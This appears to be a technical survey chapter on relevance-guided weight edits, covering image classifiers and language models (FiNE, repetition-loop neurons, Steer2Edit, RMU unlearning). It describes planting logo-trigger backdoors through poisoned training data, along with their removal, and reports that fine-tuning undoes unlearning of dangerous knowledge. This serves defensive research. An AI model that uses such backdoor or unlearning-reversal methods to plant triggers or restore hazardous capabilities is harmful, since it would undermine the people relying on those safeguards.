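Trying every layer on validation images takes time and many labelled examples. Yang and colleagues, who repaired the skin-lesion classifier discussed earlier, use relevance to choose the layer. The key comes from the corrupted image x̃, which contains the misleading cue, and the value comes from its cleaned copy x.

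The example network shows why the direction of such an edit matters. Suppose x3 is a misleading patch, so A = (3, 1, 1) is the corrupted input and (3, 1, 0) is its cleaned copy. The patch acts through h2, which is 2 on A and 1 on the cleaned copy, and it raises g from 2.5 to 3. The minimum-norm update that lowers h2 to 1 on A changes its incoming weights by −(3, 1, 1)/11. This lowers g to 2.5 on A, but on the cleaned copy it also lowers h2 to 0.09 and g to 2.05. The patch therefore still adds 0.45 to the output, compared with 0.5 before the edit. Most of the change is to the weight from x1, and x1 has the same value in both inputs. The smallest update that leaves h2 unchanged on the cleaned copy sets the weight from x3 to h2 to zero, so the patch no longer affects g. Adjusting d for the keys of other images moves the update towards this solution.

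To score a layer, Yang and colleagues use integrated gradients with the corrupted image as the baseline, applied to the layer's activations instead of the pixels:

Mᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂aᵢ dα

Here aᵢ is one of the layer's activations and f is the network's prediction. The method multiplies the list M by the edit direction d to get a matrix M·dᵀ. The layer's score is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. At a single position, this equals the length of M times the length of d. A layer scores highly when removing the cue changes activations that matter to the prediction, and when the key is unlike those of ordinary images. The method edits the layer with the highest score.

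Yang and colleagues justify comparing layers with a lemma that the attributions in every layer add up to the change in the prediction. The lemma is not exact for hidden layers. In the example network, going from B to A raises output 2 from 0 to 2. The attributions of the inputs add up to 2, but those of h1 and h2 add up to only 1.5. The formula multiplies h1's total change by an average gradient, as if h1 rose steadily along the way, but h1 stays at zero for the first third. The scores are also rough because, in practice, Yang and colleagues estimate the integral from only two points.

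To test whether the scores were still useful, they edited the layers of twelve networks one at a time and ranked the results. The highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit in four of five ResNet-18s, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. These networks had 8, 16 and 12 candidate layers respectively, so random choices would have done much worse. Hase and colleagues found almost no such relation for causal tracing in language models. One difference is that the score used here takes account of the edit's direction, so it estimates where an edit would have an effect as well as where the cue passes through. Twelve networks are too few to show how reliable the score is.

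The program then edits in rounds. In each round, it takes gradient steps on the chosen layer, returning the weights to the allowed direction every ten steps. It then measures how far the predictions for the two images still differ and how much overall accuracy has fallen. If the predictions still differ too much, it scores the layers again and may choose another one. It stops when the difference is small enough. It also stops if the loss of accuracy exceeds a set limit, in which case it discards the last round. The limit was 3% for hidden triggers, 5% for the skin lesions and 7% for artificial misleading cues. Yang and colleagues match the whole image rather than a marked region, as Santurkar and colleagues did in their best results.

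### What the layer edits achieved

Yang and colleagues first tried to remove backdoors. To create the backdoors, they blended a half-transparent logo into a small share of the training images, 1% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet, and labelled those images with the attacker's chosen class. The trained networks gave that class to most images with the logo. In the table, attack success is the share of images with the logo that receive the attacker's class.

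| Repair | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
| Edit of the final layer | 1 | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Edit of chosen layers | 1 | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
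| Edit of chosen layers | 20 | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

Editing with a single cleaned image disabled most of the backdoor. On ImageNet, editing chosen layers with one image lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for editing only the final layer and 0.2 points for editing chosen layers with 20 images. The choice of layer seems to have helped against the attack, but the comparison with the final layer doesn't isolate its effect, because the method that chooses layers can also edit several of them. Results also varied with the logo. With a different logo on ImageNet, the attack still succeeded 6.15% of the time after editing chosen layers with one cleaned image, and 15.24% of the time after editing the final layer.

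Editing the network using a logo in one position also reduced attack success in other positions. Yang and colleagues trained a network to respond to the logo in five positions, then edited it using one image with the logo at the bottom right. Attack success fell from 99.7% to 6.4% in that position and to between 8.9% and 9.5% in the three other positions they report. Some carry-over is expected because a convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image.

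Their next test used a cue that pointed to the correct class. They added the logo to half of the CIFAR-10 training images of one class. The network then recognised that class in 100% of test images with the logo and 94.42% of those without. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images widened the gap, to 99.62% with the logo and 88.97% without. Editing chosen layers with one cleaned image reduced the gap to 1.86 points but lowered overall accuracy from 94.00% to 92.93%. Editing with 20 cleaned images reduced the gap to 0.12 points and left overall accuracy at 93.99%.

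A small gap can be misleading by itself. P-ClArC, an older method that projects the cue out of the network's activations, cut the gap to 0.23 points, but only because the network recognised the class in just 17% of images with or without the logo. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, 2024) addresses this kind of overcorrection by applying P-ClArC conditionally, using information from the model and its explanations. On skin lesions and artificial bird images, this reduced the harm to useful features while keeping reliance on the misleading ones low.

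Cues that occur naturally may be harder to remove than a pasted logo. In the Waterbirds images, the background misleads a classifier that distinguishes land birds from water birds. Editing with ten cleaned images raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images from 62.90% to 69.18%, so most of the errors in that group remained. Overall accuracy barely changed. On the skin lesions, where the coloured patches are easier to cover up, editing only the final layer left a gap of 4.5 points, three points more than editing chosen layers.

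The method also needs more than a small number of cleaned images. Someone has to know what the cue is and remove it convincingly from at least one image. The program also needs ordinary images to calculate the key statistics and labelled images to check the accuracy budget.

### SALVE and the suppression threshold

Individual neurons in a late layer often help recognise several things. *SALVE* therefore edits features, which are combinations of activations. An autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce its own input, finds these features in the activations just before the classifier's final layer. A penalty on the autoencoder's internal values makes it represent each image with only a few features. For ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of photographs, most classes had one dominant feature. A variant of Grad-CAM that starts from a feature instead of a class score maps the part of an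 image that activates the feature. The map for a feature linked to golf balls covered the ball, while the maps for weaker features covered its surface texture and parts of the club.

The edit then rescales the weights in the final layer. To suppress a feature, it changes the weight from activation j to a class score as follows:

w′ⱼ = wⱼ · max(0, 1 − α·|cⱼ|)

Here cⱼ measures how strongly the autoencoder uses activation j to represent the feature, and α sets the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus enhances the feature. The target neuron is in effect a class score, and the edit changes the weights leading directly to it. All earlier weights stay the same, so the features do not change.

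The critical suppression threshold is the smallest α that brings the score of an image's own class down to zero, leaving out the bias. If z is the original score and aⱼ the activations, a linear estimate gives

α_crit ≈ z / Σ |cⱼ|·wⱼ·aⱼ

Each product wⱼ·aⱼ is the relevance of activation j to the class score. The threshold is therefore low when most of the relevance comes from activations that belong to the feature. Suppose g in the example network is a class score and a feature has c = 0.8 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. On C, which reaches g only through h1, the estimate is 4/(0.8·4) = 1.25, which is exact. On A, the estimate is 3/(0.8·2 + 0.2·1) = 1.67, but the true threshold is 5, because the weight from h1 reaches zero at α = 1.25 and cannot fall further, while the smaller contribution from h2 lasts until α = 5.

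The estimate was a reasonable lower bound for ResNet-18 but was much too low for a vision transformer, an image network built from attention layers. A network can stop predicting a class well before that class's score reaches zero, because another class only needs a higher score. The study therefore also recorded the α at which accuracy on a class fell to 50%. This α was close to the calculated threshold in ResNet-18 but further from it in the transformer.

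Suppressing the main church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other nine classes. This is a weak test of precision, because a large negative bias on the church output would do the same. A rank-one edit of the final layer, computed from a single church image, gave similar results, as did steering the activations at run time.

One feature shared between classes responded to towers on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which the network could still recognise from other features. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly when the feature was suppressed and fell when it was enhanced. Someone editing the network who looked only at pictures containing towers would not have expected this effect.

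The method was less precise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The autoencoder found more features that several classes shared, and stronger edits affected more classes besides the intended one. Steering with the same feature had nearly the same side effects, which suggests that the feature caused them rather than the weight rule. Results also depended on the batch size used to train the classifier. Editing could suppress every class after training with batches of 8 to 16 images, but could only partly suppress some classes after training with batches of 64 to 128. The proposed explanation is that training with large batches mixes features together more, though the study did not test this directly.

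### Training the relevance map instead

So far relevance has helped to choose what to edit, and the edit has aimed at activations or outputs. One can also aim at the relevance map itself, either during training or, with some recent methods, by editing a finished network until its map provably meets a condition. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced an influential version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). Someone marks the parts of the training inputs that should not affect the answer, and the training loss includes a penalty of the form

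λ · Σ mᵢ · (∂F/∂xᵢ)²

where mᵢ is 1 for the marked parts and 0 elsewhere, F is the sum of the logarithms of the class probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to the marked parts. Unlike the edits above, this changes weights throughout the network.

A network can also satisfy such a measure in unwanted ways. Hobson (2022), in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, reports an informal attempt that failed. He wanted a classifier that could tell dogs from wolves without relying on grass or snow. He planned to mark the animal in every training image and reward the network for placing relevance there. Gradient training allows this because the relevance calculation is differentiable. Once trained, the network would not need the markings. He tried the same idea on a smaller problem based on MNIST, a set of handwritten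 digits, and the network learned to score well on the relevance measure without learning what he wanted. He gives no figures and does not explain how the network did this, so his account cannot show how common the problem is or whether another relevance rule would have avoided it.

The example network shows one way this could happen. Suppose x2 should not matter, and the penalty is the squared gradient of g with respect to x2 on input A. The gradient is −0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. Raising the weight from h2 to g from 0.5 to 1 makes the two paths from x2 cancel, which reduces both the penalty and the relevance of x2 on A to zero. On B, where h1 is off, the same change raises the relevance of x2 from 0.5 to 1. Someone who looked only at the map for A would think the problem was solved, although the network now relies more on x2 on inputs like B. Computing the penalty on B as well would expose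 this failure, but training data never cover every combination of active neurons.

Published studies report more success. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) penalises a network when the evidence for its decision lies well outside regions that people have marked as relevant. Accuracy improved in image classification and in models that decide where to click on a computer screen. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, 2026) also aims to reduce reliance on misleading cues, but with less marking work, because a large vision-language model turns an expert's general description of a class into corrections for individual images. Better accuracy is stronger evidence than a better map, especially on images where the cue is absent or points to the wrong class. Hobson's result is a reason to ask for that kind of accuracy test, though it does not contradict these studies.

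Yang and colleagues compared an edit with a training method that includes integrated gradients in its loss. Each test image had a handwritten digit in one half and an uninformative patch in the other, and they measured how much the network treated the patch as evidence. Training with integrated gradients reduced this leakage from 3.597 to 3.417 but lowered accuracy from 99.17% to 94.14%. Editing chosen layers with one cleaned image reduced leakage to 2.417, about two thirds of its original value, with an accuracy of 99.03%. Yang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with relevance maps but do not report how the networks behave when the patch is changed or removed.

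## Edits to neurons in language models

Most of the edits to image models targeted the output of a whole layer. Researchers who edit language models more often pick out a few neurons, but they usually change the weights leading out of a neuron rather than into it. This changes the neuron's effect but not its activation. These experiments therefore don't directly test the relevance-guided procedure, only a similar one.

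### Incoming and outgoing weights

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, several thousand long in a large model, and every layer adds something to the list. Within a layer, attention comes first, and then the feed-forward or MLP block, which contains the neurons, processes each token separately. If x is the list that enters the block, the activation of neuron i is

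aᵢ = φ(inᵢ · x)

and the block adds this to the token's list:

Σ aᵢ · outᵢ

Here inᵢ lists the neuron's incoming weights and outᵢ lists its outgoing weights. Each has one weight for every number in the token's list. The dot in the first formula means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Many recent models use the gated neurons described earlier, whose activation is the product of two terms with separate incoming weights, but their outgoing weights work the same way.

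Changing inᵢ alters the neuron's activation, while changing outᵢ leaves it the same on any given text, because the activation depends only on earlier blocks. However, if changing outᵢ makes the model write different words, the neuron then receives different inputs, and its activation can change.

Whether a weight is upstream depends on which neuron is the target. An early neuron's outgoing weights are upstream of neurons in later layers, so editing them can raise or lower a later target's activation.

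In the example network, h1's outgoing weights are 1 to g and 2 to k. On input A, multiplying both weights by 1.5 leaves h1 at 2 but raises g from 3 to 4 and k from 2 to 4. Multiplying h1's incoming weights by 1.5 instead raises h1 to 3 and gives the same g and k. The two edits give the same outputs on every input because h1 is a ReLU neuron without a bias.

Other edits have no such equivalent. On B, h1 is off, so changing its outgoing weights cannot affect the outputs, but changing its incoming weights can switch it on. On A, reversing the signs of h1's outgoing weights lowers g to zero, while deleting h1 would leave g at 1. No change to h1's incoming weights can lower g below 1, because h1's activation cannot be negative. In a gated neuron, multiplying one of the two sets of incoming weights by −1 reverses the sign of the activation, so any rescaling of the outgoing weights can also be done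 on the incoming side.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that help a model recall a particular fact. They used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and applied integrated gradients to the activations in its feed-forward blocks, with zero activation as the baseline. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by about 31%. These experiments changed the activations at run time and left the weights unchanged.

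One method replaces a fact by editing neurons' outgoing weights, subtracting a multiple of the vector that represents the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for the new one. About a third of these edits produced the new answer.

The method did worse in a later comparison on larger models. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang et al., 2025) tested it by trying to make models give new, false answers about facts. GPT-J's score for giving the new answers fell from 21.5% before editing to 18.1% afterwards, and the scores of Llama 2 and Llama 3 also fell. Relevance had helped to find neurons that affected BERT's answers, but adding fixed vectors to those neurons' outgoing weights was not a reliable way to change answers.

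### Multi-modal neurons

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, used gradient steps to choose the change. They worked with LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two language models that write captions for images. They scored each neuron's contribution to a word t in the caption as

score = aᵢ · (outᵢ · vₜ)

where vₜ is the list of weights that the model uses to calculate the score of word t from the final token list. This counts only the neuron's direct effect on the word and ignores its effects through later layers. For a picture of a church, the top neuron in LLaVA was one whose outgoing weights favoured the tokens "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche".

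They also checked which part of the image activated the neurons by recording the neurons' activations at each image patch and marking the patches above the 95th percentile. In LLaVA, the marked patches mostly covered the object that the word named. This links an image region to a few neurons, as the relevance-guided procedure requires, but in the reverse order, since they chose the neurons from the word and then used the region as a check.

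To test whether these neurons affect the caption, they first added random noise to the outgoing weights of the top five neurons for a word. For one picture of a tree, disturbing the neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish, while disturbing five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

To replace one word with another, they again took the top five neurons and ran 1,000 gradient steps on the outgoing weights of each. With v₀ for the old word and v₁ for the new one, the loss was

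a · (out + Δ) · (v₀ − v₁) + β · ‖Δ‖

where Δ is the change to the outgoing weights, ‖Δ‖ is its length and β is 4. The first term falls as the neuron's contribution shifts from the old word to the new one, and the second penalises large changes. The activation a is a fixed number in this loss, so the program doesn't need to rerun the model at each step.

The best direction for Δ is always v₁ − v₀, which adds the new word's vector and subtracts the old one's. Dai and colleagues made much the same change without gradient steps. The penalty controls only how far the weights move in that direction. However far they have already moved, moving one more unit lowers the first term by a · ‖v₁ − v₀‖ and raises the penalty by 4. If a · ‖v₁ − v₀‖ is less than 4, the weights stay almost where they were. If it is greater, they keep moving until the steps run out. With a step size of 0.001, 1,000 plain gradient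 steps move them by about a · ‖v₁ − v₀‖ − 4. A penalty on the squared length of Δ would have given the change a natural stopping point.

In the published examples, the edit replaced the cat in the caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" with a monkey, a food or a computer. Changing "bird" to "cat" on the basis of one photograph also changed the caption of another photograph of a bird, but not the caption of a photograph of a river with no bird. Some captions became strange, such as one that mentioned a clock three times. Pan and colleagues report only example captions for these edits, with no success rate. The method replaces a single token, so it cannot handle words that the model splits into several tokens.

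### FiNE

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduces FiNE, a method that uses the same contribution score to change facts in text-only models. For each token of the old answer, FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact in total. It adds a learned vector to the outgoing weights of each selected neuron.

Unlike the caption edits, FiNE runs the whole model at every step, so the gradient accounts for later layers. The loss has three terms, and the main one raises the probability of the new answer. Another keeps the model's predictions for the earlier words of the prompt close to what they were, and the last penalizes repeating the new answer. FiNE never edits the last few layers. An edit changes about 80,000 to 100,000 weights, compared with 45 to 67 million for ROME, which changes the outgoing weights of every neuron in one layer.

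Pan and colleagues compared the methods on false facts from Wikidata. The table shows the results for Llama 3. All values are percentages except fluency, which is lower when the model repeats itself.

| Method | New answer | New answer, subject renamed | Other facts about the subject kept | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.1 | 23.1 | – | 607 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 | 591 |
| FiNE | 100 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 567 |
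| FiNE, random neurons | 100 | 79.0 | 84.1 | 557 |
| FiNE, last layers included | 100 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 411 |

FiNE preserved other facts about the same subject far better than ROME. In one example, the edit changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. The model then output the Czech Republic as her birthplace when edited with ROME, but still output Seattle when edited with FiNE.

Most of this advantage seems to come from confining the edit to a few neurons, since the row for random neurons shows that editing them kept 84.1% of the other facts, twice as many as ROME. Results on Llama 2 support this. When FiNE could use only layer 5, the layer that ROME edits, it gave the new answer about as often as ROME but kept 80.2% of the other facts, compared with 49.1% for ROME. The choice of neurons mattered more when the test question used another name for the subject. In GPT-J, it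 also affected how often the edit itself succeeded, which was 85.6% of the time with random neurons and 99.8% with selected ones.

Nearly all the questions in the test of other facts ask something else about the same subject, and fewer than 1% ask about a different one. But the neurons FiNE selects often relate to the answer. To change the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu in GPT-J, FiNE selected neurons whose outgoing weights favoured words such as "Delhi" and "Mumbai". Since the edit takes effect whenever those neurons are active, the most likely side effects are on questions about other Indian people and places, which the test hardly covers.

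The new facts also had little influence on the model's reasoning. On questions that required combining the new fact with another, Llama 3 scored 38.3% after a FiNE edit and 34.5% after a ROME edit, compared with 22.8% before editing. On questions about logical consequences of the new fact, it scored 22.4%, almost the same as the 21.7% before editing.

### One neuron and repetition loops

The edits described so far replace one answer with another. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to correct a general fault in four Gemma 4 models. When asked for a long list, the models sometimes repeat themselves until they run out of space. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41.

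The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already used. A strong penalty can do harm because some text requires repeated tokens. With the penalty at 1.30, the model E4B ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task, and in at least 20 of them it used commands that do not exist.

Lazaridis and colleagues recorded a response that looped and scored each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the repeated token's log probability, summed over the response. They then rescaled the outgoing weights of high-scoring neurons and generated complete responses to see whether the loops stopped. A factor of zero removes a neuron's effect, a factor above 1 strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses it. Because Gemma's neurons are gated, applying the same factors to one set of incoming weights would have had exactly the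 same effect on the outputs.

In E2B, zeroing the outgoing weights of the three layer 10 neurons that most promoted the loop reduced the number of loops in 128 runs from 13 to 4. The remaining loops settled on other constellations, so other neurons could apparently sustain the fault. Reversing a single neuron stopped all the loops but lowered the score on one benchmark by about 2.6 points. The selected edit multiplied that neuron's outgoing weights by −0.8 and those of a neuron in layer 12 by 3. It also produced no loops in 128 runs, and its largest loss on any of five benchmarks was 0.74 points.

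Those runs used the prompts and random seeds that had guided the choice of edit. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore ran a second test with new seeds and six other prompts, four of which reworded the original ones. In each model, they also tried five random edits of the same size and type in the same layers. The table gives the number of runs with loops, with the average for the random edits in the last column.

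| Model | Selected edit | Original test, 128 runs | New test, 96 runs | Random edits, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons rescaled | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B. Editing three of its 430,080 neurons greatly reduced looping, and every random edit left many more loops. But all the loops in the new test came from the four reworded prompts. The two prompts on new subjects produced none before or after editing, so the test cannot show whether the edits prevent loops on other kinds of list.

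In the new test, the single-neuron edit from the paper's title reduced the number of loops in E2B only from 6 to 4, stopping five and causing three new ones. The two-neuron edit reduced loops more, but it also did harm that the benchmarks did not detect. E2B reached a natural end in 81 of 96 runs, down from 90, and its lists contained about seven fewer distinct items on average. These losses occurred when the model reasoned before answering, a mode in which the unedited model never looped in the new test.

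The edit to the 26B model did not clearly work. This model is a mixture of experts: each layer has 128 small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. Lazaridis and colleagues permanently switched off three experts that the model selected much more often during a loop than before it. In the new test, this did no better than switching off three random experts. Changing the neurons that all tokens share was not a workable alternative, because one such edit lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 34 points.

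When the 26B and 31B models could write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, editing reduced exact repetition but often replaced it with endless self-correction. On three difficult prompts, the number of runs with either failure rose with editing from 34 to 39 of 48 in the 26B model and from 32 to 38 in the 31B model. One likely reason is that the models lacked the facts they needed to list, and weakening the neurons that sustain a loop does not supply those facts.

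The scores were also unstable. When Lazaridis and colleagues reranked the neurons using other looping responses to the same prompt, the rank correlation averaged 0.06 for E4B and 0.12 for 31B. In the 31B model, zeroing only the neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts left at least 9 loops in 64 runs, while zeroing the combined set of neurons selected separately for each prompt left none. Relevance therefore identified candidate neurons, and trial edits determined which of them worked.

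The best layer to edit was also hard to predict from the scores. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 produce the repeated word, but setting neurons in layer 15 to zero made the loops worse. The most useful neuron was in layer 10, and it changes the word's probability by less than 0.0001 at any one token. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that its small influence adds up over hundreds of tokens, which a score based on a single token would miss.

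They also edited a model from another family, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared the edit with training. Reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of responses flagged for repetition from 181 to 104 out of 400. Training the model to prefer other words at the point where loops begin reduced that number to zero, but needed 20,000 generated pairs of examples. The number of responses that reached a natural end rose from 95 to 166 with the edit and to 189 with training, a smaller difference between the two methods.

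### Steer2Edit

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calculates the change directly from a steering vector, rather than finding a good factor for each neuron by trial, which takes many runs. The steering vector v is the difference between a block's average output on responses that show a behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request, and its average output on responses that do not. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this vector at every token, whereas *Steer2Edit* builds it into the weights of selected neurons and attention heads.

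For a neuron, the method edits the outgoing weights. It first measures how closely the neuron's average output agrees with the steering vector:

g = cos(v, out · μ)

Here μ is the neuron's average activation, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways and 0 when they are at right angles. The size of the edit is then

max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings. Neurons with a weak connection to the behaviour fall below the threshold ρα and stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so a neuron with g = 0.5 gets an edit of size 1, one with g = −0.35 gets an edit of size 0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets none.

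If the neuron's average activation is positive, the method scales v to length 1 and adds that multiple of it to the outgoing weights. This strengthens a neuron that already supports the behaviour and reduces how much an opposing neuron works against it. The effect grows with the neuron's activation, as with other weight changes but unlike with steering.

Attention heads take many inputs, so the method must also select which inputs trigger the edit. It selects the combination that already makes the head's output align with v. This step makes no difference for a single neuron, because the only input to its outgoing weights is its activation.

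Sun and colleagues prove that an edit must point along the direction v to leave everything at right angles to v unchanged. This guarantee applies to the edited component's output, but it does not rule out side effects on the model's answers, because later layers can turn a change along v into changes in other directions.

At equal performance on other tasks, the edited models beat the best steering method by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. These results support changing selected components over adding a constant at every token. Like the results from other outgoing edits, though, they don't show the effect of changing a neuron's activation through its incoming weights.

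### Removing components

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses LRP to decide which components to remove from Llama and OPT models. A component can be a single weight, a neuron or an attention head. Removing one doesn't require choosing the direction or size of a change. Removing an incoming weight can change a neuron's activation, while removing an outgoing weight changes only the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. Removing the whole neuron ends that effect.

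One method calculates each component's average relevance on two sets of text, one ordinary and one that brings out an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies. It then removes the components that are much more relevant to the unwanted behaviour than to ordinary text. The model needs no fine-tuning afterwards.

In the example network, the effect of an edit depends heavily on the choice of texts. Suppose A brings out the unwanted behaviour and C stands for ordinary inputs. The connection from h1 to g has a relevance of 2 on A and 4 on C, while the connection from h2 to g has 1 on A and 0 on C, so the editor removes the second connection. This lowers g from 3 to 2 on A and leaves it at 4 on C, but it also lowers g from 2 to 0 on B, because B reaches g only through h2. The editor could not have foreseen the effect on B from the relevances on A and C.

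Averaging can also hide a component that matters. If its relevance is strongly positive on half of the ordinary texts and strongly negative on the other half, the average is close to zero and the component looks safe to remove.

Hatefi and colleagues use the same ranking to make models smaller, by removing the components with the least relevance on general text.

### Training a layer towards a set value

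Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does change activations, and it gives them a target. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with multiple-choice questions that test for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The aim is to make a model lose such knowledge. The target is the whole list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for each token, not the activation of a single neuron. The loss is

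‖h(t) − c·u‖² on dangerous text + α · ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on ordinary text

averaged over the tokens t. Here h(t) is the layer's output during training, h₀(t) is the output of the original model, u is a random direction that stays fixed, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the squared loss for a single target activation, extended to thousands of numbers at once. The second keeps the layer's output the same on ordinary text. Gradient steps change weights only in the chosen layer and a few layers just before it, all of which are upstream of the target.

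In the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, average accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the losses were much larger in virology and computer security, two subjects close to the dangerous material. In *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that a single word from the dangerous material could also make the edited model fail on an otherwise harmless question.

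The knowledge was also easy to recover. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities of models edited with RMU. Removing certain directions from the activations also worked. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. RMU is probably easy to undo because it leaves the later layers unchanged, so an attacker only needs to bring the altered activations back to something those layers can use.

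## How an edit spreads to other inputs and neurons

The edits to language models described above changed more than their targets. RMU, for example, lowered scores on ordinary virology questions as well as dangerous ones. Such effects are hard to predict in a large network, but a short formula gives them exactly for an edit to one neuron's incoming weights.

### The interference formula

The minimum-norm update to a neuron's incoming weights is Δw = c·a/‖a‖², where a lists the activations arriving on the edit input and c is the wanted change in pre-activation. On another input the same connections carry a different list, a′. The pre-activation there changes by Σ Δwᵢ·a′ᵢ, which equals

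change on the other input = c · (a · a′) / ‖a‖²

If a′ is the same as a, the dot product a · a′ equals ‖a‖² and the change is c, as intended. If no connection is active on both inputs, the change is zero.

For the edit to both weights into g, c is 1, a is (2, 2) and ‖a‖² is 8. The arriving activations are (0, 4) on B and (4, 0) on C, so their dot products with a are both 8. The edit therefore raises g by 1 on both inputs, from 2 to 3 on B and from 4 to 5 on C, the same increase as on A.

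The formula is equivalent to c · cos θ · ‖a′‖/‖a‖, where θ is the angle between the two lists. The list for B is at 45 degrees to the list for A, which gives a cosine of 0.71, but its norm is 1.41 times as large, so the change for B is also c. An input that only partly resembles the edit input can therefore have just as large a change in the neuron's output if it activates the earlier neurons strongly.

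The relevance-guided edit changes only the weight from h1 to g. The formula still applies if a and a′ include only the connections that may change. On B it gives 1·(2·0)/4 = 0, so the restricted edit has no effect there. On C it gives 1·(2·4)/4 = 2, twice the effect of the unrestricted edit.

No other choice of g's incoming weights would have lowered the total. The list for A, (2, 2), is halfway between (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the change in g on A is the average of the changes on B and C, as long as g stays on. Raising g by 1 on A therefore adds a total of 2 across B and C, and the editor can only choose how to divide it between them.

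If the incoming activations come from ReLU neurons, they are never negative, so the dot product of the activations on any two inputs is never negative either. A minimum-norm edit that raises a neuron on one input therefore never lowers it on another, and its side effects cannot average out across inputs.

An edit made for one input doesn't change the neuron's output on another input if the two have no nonzero entry in common. The earlier edit that switched h1 on for B = (0, 1, 3) leaves h1 at 4 on C = (4, 0, 0), but raises h1 on A by 2·4/10 = 0.8.

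### Several layers and other neurons

When an edit changes several layers, gradients replace the arriving activations. Let ∇y list the rates at which the target neuron's activation changes with each weight on the edit input, and let ∇q be the same list for any neuron on any input. For a small gradient step,

change in q ≈ c · (∇q · ∇y) / ‖∇y‖²

For g on B, the dot product with the rates on A is 9, so the formula predicts a rise of 9/21.75 = 0.41 from the step on all eight upstream weights. The actual rise is 0.42.

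The formula also applies to neurons the edit did not target, such as k, which h1 and h2 feed as well as g. On A, the rates for k are 6, 2 and 2 for the weights into h1 and −3, −1 and −1 for the weights into h2. Their dot product with the rates for g is 16.5, and 16.5/21.75 = 0.76, so the step raises k on A from 2 to 2.76.

The table compares the edits. On B, k stays at zero in every case.

| Weights changed | g on A | g on B | g on C | k on A | k on C |
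|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Both weights into g | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Weight from h1 to g | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| All eight upstream weights, one step | 4.07 | 2.42 | 5.13 | 2.76 | 8.83 |
| First-layer weights only, one step | 4 | 2.07 | 5.09 | 3.2 | 9.31 |

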